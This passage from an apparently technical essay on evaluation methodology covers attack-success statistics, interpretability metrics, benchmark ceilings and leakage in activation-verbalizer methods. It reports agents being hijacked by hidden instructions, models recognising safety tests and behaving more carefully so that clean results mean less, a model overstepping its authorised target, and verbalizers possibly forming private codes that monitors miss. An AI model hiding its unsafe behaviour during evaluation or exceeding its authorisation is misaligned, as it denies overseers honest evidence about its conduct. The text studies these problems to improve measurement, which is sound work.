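The second method went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The number of replies explains only part of this change, because the revised budget also cut the method from five separate searches to one, which meant it explored fewer possibilities. The exact figures could also shift in another run, since the study covers few requests and did not repeat the complete experiment.

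The first method's gain again shows that requests differ in difficulty. If every attempt at every request had a 32% chance of success, five attempts would have given a success rate of 85%. The observed rate was 66%, as we would expect if some requests were much harder than others.

### Real attackers retry

An evaluator can defend best-of-many scores by arguing that real attackers don't stop at the first refusal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports this view. CAISI's staff hid malicious instructions in data that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

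Those figures also show that a best-of-many score can add information to a one-shot rate. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, practically all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. On average about a fifth never did, so the agent resisted some attacks consistently and others only by luck, a difference that can't be seen in a one-shot rate.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, accept best-case success as a legitimate measure but object that it is usually published alone. They ran nine versions of one attack method against the open model Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests. An attacker who picks a version at random can expect to succeed on 39.7% of the requests, the average across versions. One who already knows the best version succeeds on 69%, and one who tries all nine succeeds on 88%. With 36 versions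 of another method, the best succeeded on 81% and the average on about 16%, but at least one version succeeded on each of the 100 requests.

Three of the nine versions, the ones allowed the most rounds, scored 53%, 55% and 69% separately and 88% together. Maple and colleagues take the gap between 69% and 88% as a sign that different versions succeed on different requests, but trying more versions also means making more attempts. If the three versions' successes were independent, together they would cover 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%, so the gap is no larger than independence would produce. Showing that variety matters would require running the best version three times and finding that it covers fewer requests than the three different versions do.

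Whether the defence applies also depends on how easily an attacker can retry. CAISI limits its argument to attackers who can try repeatedly without significant expense, which may fit someone sending malicious emails better than someone whose account is closed after a few suspicious requests. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. Someone stealing files knows when they arrive, but someone who asks for dangerous technical instructions and receives 392 different replies may be unable to tell which one is correct. In an evaluation, a judge or scoring program makes that choice.

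Even where unlimited retries are realistic, the best-case score may be useless for choosing between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 advanced models. Every model failed at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and even a model that was hijacked only once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed. That result tells a buyer that agents built on any of these models can be hijacked, but only the number of successful attacks, which differed sharply between models, helps in choosing one.

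### What to report with a best-of-many score

Evaluators should report three numbers alongside a best-of-many score: the attempts allowed per goal, the one-shot rate, and the score of the plain request with the same number of attempts. Comparing the score with the one-shot rate shows how much of it comes from retrying, and comparing it with the plain-request score shows how much comes from the attack method. If an attack gets five replies per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request five times as well as once. They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which would reveal any rankings that change as attempts increase.

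Some attack methods query other models or run long calculations before they send anything to the target model, so two methods with the same number of replies may use very different amounts of computing. Nguyen and colleagues advise reporting this computing separately.

Evaluators need to plan for this before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rate are often ambiguous and that the code for computing it is often missing. They ran their own experiments because existing records lacked the necessary detail. If evaluators store the judge's verdict on every attempt, rather than only whether each goal was eventually achieved, anyone can work out the score for any smaller number of attempts.

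### The best match among many candidates

Interpretability researchers can get the same inflation without an attacker. MCC, a disentanglement metric, matches each true factor with one of a network's codes. When there are many more codes than factors, this matching in effect makes one attempt per code for each factor and keeps the best.

Take one factor and *m* codes that have nothing to do with it, all measured on *n* samples. The true correlations are zero, but the measured ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The probability that a given code's correlation is larger than *t*, in either direction, is roughly e^(−*nt*²/2) or less. A correlation that large becomes likely somewhere among the *m* codes once this probability reaches about 1/*m*, because the retry formula then gives 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*m*, or about 63%. Setting e^(−*nt*²/2) equal to 1/*m* and solving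 for *t* gives the typical size of the best match:

*t* ≈ √(2 ln *m* / *n*)

With 100 codes and 50 samples, this is √(2 × 4.605 / 50), or about 0.43. Noise alone therefore produces a correlation that might look like a modest discovery.

Joshi and colleagues derive the same formula and treat it as a lower bound on the score of random codes. It is better read as an approximation, because e^(−*nt*²/2) overstates how often large correlations occur. For normally distributed data, the average best match among 100 codes on 50 samples is about 0.38. MCC can be even lower because two factors cannot share a code.

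The formula does not explain the MCC of 0.83 that Joshi and colleagues reported for noise with twice as many samples as codes. For ten codes and 20 samples it gives 0.48, and the figure for normally distributed data is a little over 0.4. They attribute the difference to the small samples, but an exact small-sample calculation lowers the estimate. Until someone explains the 0.83, the formula is a safer estimate of how much chance alone contributes.

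It also shows that their warning level of one code per ten samples is only a rough guide, because the best match grows very slowly with the number of codes and shrinks faster with the number of samples. A language model with 4,096 codes and 300 samples is far beyond the warning level, yet the formula gives only 0.24, half the value for ten codes and 20 samples. Keeping the chance level for 100 codes at 0.1 takes about 920 samples.

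The defence based on persistent attackers does not apply here, because a researcher wants to know whether a code tracks a factor, and a match that arose by chance in one set of samples will not persist in the next. The remedy is to choose the pairs on one set of samples and compute their correlations on another. When the codes are unrelated to the factors, using 50 fresh samples lowers the average absolute correlation from about 0.38 to 0.11.

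## Scores at the ceiling and what a perfect result is worth

Scores can cluster at the top of a scale even without retrying. Sometimes the systems have become good enough to get nearly everything right, and a harder test would separate them again. In other cases, the scale gives even poor systems scores close to 100%, so harder test items wouldn't separate them.

### A baseline that inflates the score

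Interpretability researchers use a metric called *loss recovered* to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. To see how much the rebuilding loses, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The prediction error is the model's loss, and lower is better. They then run the model once more with zeros in place of the activations:

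loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose that the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.3 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 8.7 / 9.0, or 97%. If a milder replacement for the activations gave a loss of 5.0, and researchers used that as the baseline, the same SAE would score 1.7 / 2.0, or 85%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

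loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with SAE / rise in loss with baseline)

The more damage the baseline does, the smaller any SAE's damage looks beside it.

| Loss with SAE | Rise over the original 3.0 | Score against zeros (12.0) | Score against milder baseline (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 89% | 50% |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 78% | 0% |

The obvious null system is an SAE that always outputs zeros. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that this SAE scores 0%, but the metric defines that output as 0%, so the test does not reveal the problem. A better null system always outputs the average activation, which carries no information about the text the model is reading. An SAE can do this with every feature switched off, because it adds a fixed vector to each reconstruction. If the average activation gave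 a loss of 5.0, this SAE would score 78%.

An untrained network cannot serve as the null system for loss recovered. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such a network's loss is very poor with or without the SAE, so the metric makes sense only for a trained model.

The inflation also occurs in practice. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, yet GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its ability. The SAE replaced activations in the residual stream, the running total that every later layer reads. The metric's baseline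 replaces those activations with zeros, which erases everything the earlier layers computed. This makes the baseline very bad and the scores very high.

Gao and colleagues prefer to report the equivalent computing power, which is easy to interpret but requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of it. A simpler alternative is to report the rise in loss, which is 0.3 in the example. This needs no baseline, but readers have to judge whether 0.3 is a lot. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's full set of predicted probabilities before and after the replacement, so it also detects changes that leave the average loss the same. Researchers who want a percentage can use the average activation as the baseline, much as Gao and colleagues do when they measure how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations.

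Researchers still use the zero baseline, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The resulting scores can rank SAEs tested on the same layer of the same model, because those SAEs share the same baseline. The percentage misleads when people read it as the share of the model's behaviour that an SAE explains. Even a perfect score would not show that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features could rebuild every activation perfectly but have no structure worth interpreting.

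### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answer 65% correctly and skilled non-experts with web access answer 34%. The highest score it lists is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place differ by 0.75 percentage points, or one and a half questions. The standard error of a score near 95% is about twice that, 1.5 percentage points. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

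FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, is also near its ceiling. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98%, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

A ceiling score also depends on the test set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, when it ran through an adapter for its provider. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

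Ulurmak and Kurban define saturation as a benchmark's loss of ability to separate the leading systems, which can happen at scores well below 100%. They cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It affected 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old, but also 42.9% of those less than two years old.

### Errors in the answer key

Scores can level off below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. If a third are wrong, a solver who makes no mistakes scores 67%. Two models that can solve 90% and 80% of the problems score 60% and 53%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to less than 7. Someone who doesn't know about the errors will think a third of the test is still too hard for every model.

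FrontierMath had errors on this scale. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The 12 June update, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. A correct solver may still have received full credit on some of those problems, so the counts do not give the exact maximum score possible before the update.

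A score above the cap set by errors in the answer key would be suspicious, because a model can reach it only by matching wrong answers in the key, either from memory or by making the same mistakes as the question writers. Even a few errors in the key matter near the ceiling. A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond misses about seven questions, and four wrong entries in the key would account for more than half of them.

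### What easy items can still tell

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes how much each question contributes to a score. In its common two-parameter form, a test-taker with ability *θ* passes an item with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is one half. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply that chance rises around *b*. The information that the item gives about the test-taker's ability is

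*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

With *a* = 1, an item that a model passes half the time gives 0.25 units of information. An item that it passes 99% of the time gives 0.0099, so about 25 of these give as much information as one item of the first kind.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, applied this theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They dropped items that every model passed, that every model failed, or that had no valid answers, leaving 5,067 of 5,255. For HarmBench and two other benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage faded as tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

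In the analysis, a single underlying ability also explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more of HarmBench's harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, the same trade-off Desai and colleagues found. An average over all eight benchmarks can therefore rise simply because a model refuses more of everything.

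Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that the theory can recover differences that a saturated score hides. On the 1,000-item Anthropic Red Team set, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread arises because the curve relating ability to score flattens near 1, so equal gains in score require ever larger increases in ability. A model that scored 0.957 gave 43 unsafe replies and a model that scored 0.999 gave only one, so the raw counts already separate them.

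Uncertainty also grows near the ceiling. The standard error of an ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. If every item had *a* = 1, the standard error would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 unsafe replies and about 1 for the model with one. The theory can weight the few remaining failures better than a simple average does, but the estimate is still imprecise because there are so few of them.

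An evaluator who shortens a benchmark should keep some of the items that every model passes. These items cannot be used to rank the models, but a null system may fail them.

### What zero failures show

Models that all score perfectly on a safety test can't be ranked by it, but a perfect score still limits how often a model can be failing. If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the probability that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is close to 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

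In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the model has a perfect score on a test of whether it goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards. A model that overstepped 48% of the time would get through a test of ten independent trials without a failure only about once in 700 attempts, so even a short test with no failures would be strong evidence of improvement. Showing that GPT-6 Astra oversteps in fewer than 1% of cases would still take about 300 trials.

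The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attacks may look more like the test prompts than ordinary queries do, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

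### Measuring a clean result in bits

Kaur's paper, published in July 2026, expresses the value of a clean result through the likelihood ratio. It compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at some rate *p* and that it does so at half that rate. For *n* clean trials,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

The evidence in bits is the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table uses 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark.

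| Higher rate *p* | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Evidence from a clean result | Evidence from one failure | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.779 bits | 2.772 bits | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.375 bits | 0.625 bits | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.038 bits | 0.963 bits | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 0.996 bits | 460,514 |

If the higher rate is 0.1%, a clean result lowers the probability someone assigns to it from 50% to only about 44%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

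In the first row, a clean result and a single failure both favour the *lower* rate, though the clean result carries more bits. A model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. In the other rows, a failure favours the higher rate. The figures also depend on the comparison, just as loss recovered depends on its baseline. At a rate of 0.1%, comparing with a model that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, would double the value of a clean result to 0.75 bits.

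All of this assumes independent trials, and Kaur warns that adaptive red-teaming breaks the assumption. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting the probes as a hundred trials would give an upper bound of 3%, but one clean trial gives a bound of 95%. An independent repeat has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

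A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it reliably distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure then gives 3.17 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures would give only 2.92 bits. Estimating these rates requires running the campaign on models known to be safe and on a positive control, such as a model known to have the dangerous ability.

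Fixed prompts can also depend on one another, because benchmark writers often produce many variations of one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final bound.

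### Models that recognise a test

A model may get a perfect safety score because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves more carefully. If an unsafe model recognised each prompt as a test independently with probability *s*, and never failed when it did, its failure rate in the test would drop from *p* to *p*(1 − *s*). An evaluator could compensate by using more prompts. With *s* = 0.9, it would take 3,000 prompts without a failure, instead of 300, to bring the upper bound on *p* down to 1%.

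More prompts do not help if the model recognises the test as a whole and then behaves well throughout. An unsafe model then gets a clean result with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The probability that an unsafe model gets a clean result never falls below *s*, however large *n* becomes. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below *s*, even if a safe model always gets a clean result. With *s* = 0.5, a million clean prompts provide at most one bit of evidence that the model is safe, and with *s* = 0.9 they provide at most 0.15 bits. Kaur makes the more general point that if a model chooses one strategy for the whole test, all its replies together can reveal no more than that choice does.

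A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test, but it is not evidence of danger, because a safe model may also recognise the test and behave as it always does. If the model under evaluation recognises the test but the positive-control model does not, the control makes the test look better at catching unsafe behaviour than it is.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect such behaviour from the pattern of answers. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, had a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, but 35% of runs in which it was cautious throughout, because a consistently cautious model looks like an ordinary model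 that is safer.

Comparing a model's estimated ability with its own earlier record caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs. This works only if the earlier record reflects normal behaviour, and a model that had recognised every previous test would show no change. The experiment used models that followed an instruction, and these may be easier to catch than models trained to hide what they are doing.

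### Using a null system to tell the ceilings apart

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and the SAE's 97% in the worked example look much the same, but their null systems score very differently. A program that picks the same letter for every GPQA question should get about 25%, because each has four options. An SAE that ignores its input gets 78% on loss recovered. An evaluator can adjust for this by setting the null system's score to zero:

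adjusted score = (score − null score) / (100% − null score)

GPT-6 Astra's score falls only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.1%. The SAE's score falls from 97% to 85%. This matches its score against the milder baseline, because for loss recovered the adjustment is algebraically the same as changing the baseline.

The adjustment does not separate the leading models on GPQA Diamond. Separating them requires harder questions or a different kind of task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests adding images, lengthening the tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or setting problems that no human has solved. Unsolved problems can cause scores to cluster at the bottom instead. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that were open in August 2026. One model solved 3% and the other four solved none, the same score as a program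 that submits nothing.

For a safety test, the null system is a model known to behave unsafely. In OpenAI's test, this is GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in 48% of cases. Its result shows that an unsafe model can fail the test. Without such a result, a score of zero failures could mean either that the model is safe or that the test cannot detect the failure.

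## Scores earned from leaked information

The null system for GPQA ignores the input and always picks the same letter. Many tests need a null system that receives part of the input, but not the part the test is about. If a program that reads only the answer options scores 60% on a four-option test, the wording of the options reveals many of the answers.

*Leakage* occurs when the input text, the answer options or the explanation under evaluation contains enough information to earn the score without the ability or knowledge the metric should test. Unlike contamination, it does not require the system to have trained on the test items.

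### Turning activations into words

Some interpretability methods use one language model, the verbalizer, to describe the activations of another, the target, in plain English. These methods are meant to reveal *privileged information*, meaning facts about the target that nobody could get by reading its input or asking it questions.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two of these methods on a benchmark from earlier studies. In a typical item, the target processes text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Patchscopes copies the activation at a single token (a word or part of a word) into a verbalizer with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) copies the activations at every token into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them. As a control,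 the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question without the activations (zero-shot prompting).

| Method | What the answering model receives | Average score, Llama 3 | Average score, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations at every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation at one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Zero-shot control | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

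The control is a null system because it has no access to the target's activations, yet it matched LIT on Llama 3 and beat it on Ministral. The benchmark is therefore degenerate as a measure of privileged information. LIT must get something from the activations, since it has no other way to learn that the text was about the United States, but it may be getting only the text itself.

On Llama 3, LIT beat the control on two of the six kinds of question, athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and their positions (0.66 against 0.59). It lost on matching foods to countries (0.45 against 0.58). The two wins are weak evidence of extra information, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and LIT, unlike the control, had been trained to answer briefly.

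Patchscopes' score of 0.38 benefits from a best-of-many rule. The researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any of the outputs was correct. With activations from a single layer, inserted at a single layer, the average drops to about 0.10.

### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The zero-shot control shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but a verbalizer can use this shortcut only if the activations preserve the text. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations at Llama 3's fifteenth layer. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.

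With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 0.64, matching both LIT and the control with the original text. With the activation at one token, it scored about 0.3, below Patchscopes' best-of-many score of 0.38 but well above its single-layer score of 0.10. A verbalizer could therefore get LIT's score by recovering the text and answering from its general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way, but it does show that the benchmark could not detect it if it did.

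### Giving the two models different knowledge

In these tests, the target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so both could already name the currency of the United States. To ensure the target had information that the verbalizer lacked, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies.

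In the first version, the attributes fitted the names. For example, someone with an Italian-sounding name came from Italy. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. The zero-shot control, which had never encountered these people, scored 36%, so stereotypes alone could account for a good part of LIT's score. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. When they made up the attributes as well as the people, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

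They also tried the reverse, where the verbalizer had trained on the invented people and the target had not. The scores below are averages across the six attributes.

| Target trained on the people | Verbalizer trained on the people | Score expected from a faithful method | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | High | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | High | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | No better than guessing | 0.27 | 0.37 |

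Both methods score as highly on the null system, the target in the last row, as on the target that had learned the facts. The scores depend on what the verbalizer knows. Guessing may account for part of the scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the larger dataset on which the verbalizer trained.

The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The verbalizers may have missed information in the activations, or the activations may have held little information in readable form. The latter is hard to rule out, because a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 in the second row's setting.

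### Newer methods and their controls

*Activation oracles* are verbalizers trained on a much wider range of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on secrets that never appear in the input, so the prompts alone could not reveal the answers. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, even on unrelated text. Planted secrets may therefore be easier to read than information in an ordinary model, although the researchers who trained the secret-word models had mixed in 90% general chat data to reduce this effect.

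Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an oracle on identical phrases from different situations. They gave a model mathematics problems, some complete and some missing a necessary measurement, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning in both conditions. An oracle that read the model's state should have answered differently in the two conditions. The tested oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

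On some politically censored topics, an oracle given no activations revealed more than it did with real activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship in its own underlying model. An oracle's correct answer about what the target is hiding may therefore come from the oracle itself.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some of these negative results reflect poor measurement. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle that answered "No" by default had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But the probability it assigned to "Yes" ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. The comparison of the 54 pairs may have missed similar differences, since it used only the final classifications. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle explained a model's changes of mind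 worse than a text-only baseline when it received one activation, but better when it received 50, so a comparison with such a baseline can be unfair if the oracle receives too few activations.

#### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which learn to describe activations without any question-and-answer data. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer writes an explanation of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The score is the share of variance explained:

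1 − (reconstruction error / error from always predicting the average activation)

Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. A verbalizer could also score well by copying the input text, because the reconstructor could process the copy and produce nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbalizer can't copy a whole training text, because explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. However, they did see explanations that quoted whole sentences.

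They also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their quantitative tests. They use those tests only to compare NLAs with one another, which doesn't require a zero-shot control.

The researchers ran three experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 to support a stronger claim, that NLAs can reveal when a model suspects a test without saying so. NLA explanations mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned it. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate stayed level or fell. Neither result rules out leakage, because a verbalizer that recovered the text and classified it as a test would produce the same pattern.

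The remaining experiment is better in this respect. The researchers added a vector to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested, and the explanations changed accordingly, even on evaluations where the responses never mentioned testing. This positive control shows that an NLA can detect a planted signal, though a suspicion that arises naturally may be weaker.

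#### Later tests of NLAs

Two later studies compared models that read the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. Identical text led to three different answers, which text recovery cannot explain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, which should cancel most of what the shared text contributed. Their verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models. Both results are good evidence that NLAs can report more than the text, but both again involved planted secrets.

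Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the zero-shot control on traits nobody had planted: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B about each trait in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text, so NLAs beat a control that LIT had failed to beat.

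Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a capable model could get the information from the text. As Bazzani and Mossing interpret the result, the explanations may have drawn out information that Qwen3-8B encoded but could not state. Alternatively, training may have taught the verbalizer to infer such traits from recovered text. A tighter control would be to train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of description from the text instead of the activations.

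Bazzani and Mossing also found that the reconstruction score kept improving while performance on two of their tests, including the one on historical period, declined after the early stages of training, possibly because text from the input helps the reconstructor more than the information an auditor wants does.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and measured which changes to the prompt removed it. For example, Google's Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A language model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with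 the transcript alone. This task requires knowledge of causes, and the relevant cause appeared explicitly in NLA explanations for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The tools may still help with questions about what a model represents.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Information can also leak through an explanation's form. Some methods explain an image classifier's decision by selecting the few pixels that matter most. A common test gives only those pixels to a second model and scores the explanation by how well that model predicts the class.

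Suppose the selector marks the leftmost pixel of every cat picture and the rightmost pixel of every dog picture, and both pixels are always black. The second model can predict the class perfectly from the pixel's position, although the pixel has nothing to do with cats or dogs. A 28-by-28-pixel picture has 784 positions, so one marked pixel could identify any of 784 classes.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that methods can learn such codes when they train the selector and the second model together. Their remedy was to train the second model separately, on randomly selected pixels. The leftmost pixel then appears as often for cats as for dogs, so its position carries no information and the score in the example falls to 50%.

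Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a general definition. An explanation encodes the answer if the selector's choice adds information about the class beyond the values of the chosen pixels:

*P*(class | pixel values) ≠ *P*(class | pixel values, and the selector chose these pixels)

For the black pixels above, the probability of the correct class is 1/2 on the left and 1 on the right. Puli and colleagues also proved that training on random selections does not always rank honest explanations above encoding ones. For example, in a picture of three pixels, each black or white at random, the class could match the first pixel if the third is white and the second pixel otherwise. One selector checks the third pixel and displays whichever of the other two decides the class.

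The second model has learned from random selections that the class matches a displayed first or second pixel 75% of the time, so it always predicts a match. It is right 100% of the time with this selector, but 75% of the time with one that always displays the first pixel. The explanation that hides the third pixel's role therefore scores higher. Puli and colleagues' own metric subtracts a penalty for the information in the selector's choice.

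The outline of a deleted region can leak the class too. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found this in tests that delete the pixels a method ranks as most important and measure how much accuracy drops. If a method correctly picks out the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a model retrained on such pictures can recognise the outline. Accuracy then stays high, which lowers the method's score even though it found the right pixels. In tests that keep only the important pixels, the same outline raises the score. Rong and colleagues make the hole hard to detect by filling it with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels.

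An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor also train together, so they could develop a private code that human readers would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score dropped only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an outside model reword explanations from another NLA. The resulting loss was only 2.1% of the distance to a different activation's explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a stricter check by also scoring explanations with a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer.

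These checks can detect a private code but not copied input. For example, a French translation of the input still contains the same information, so an independent reconstructor can use it just as well.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

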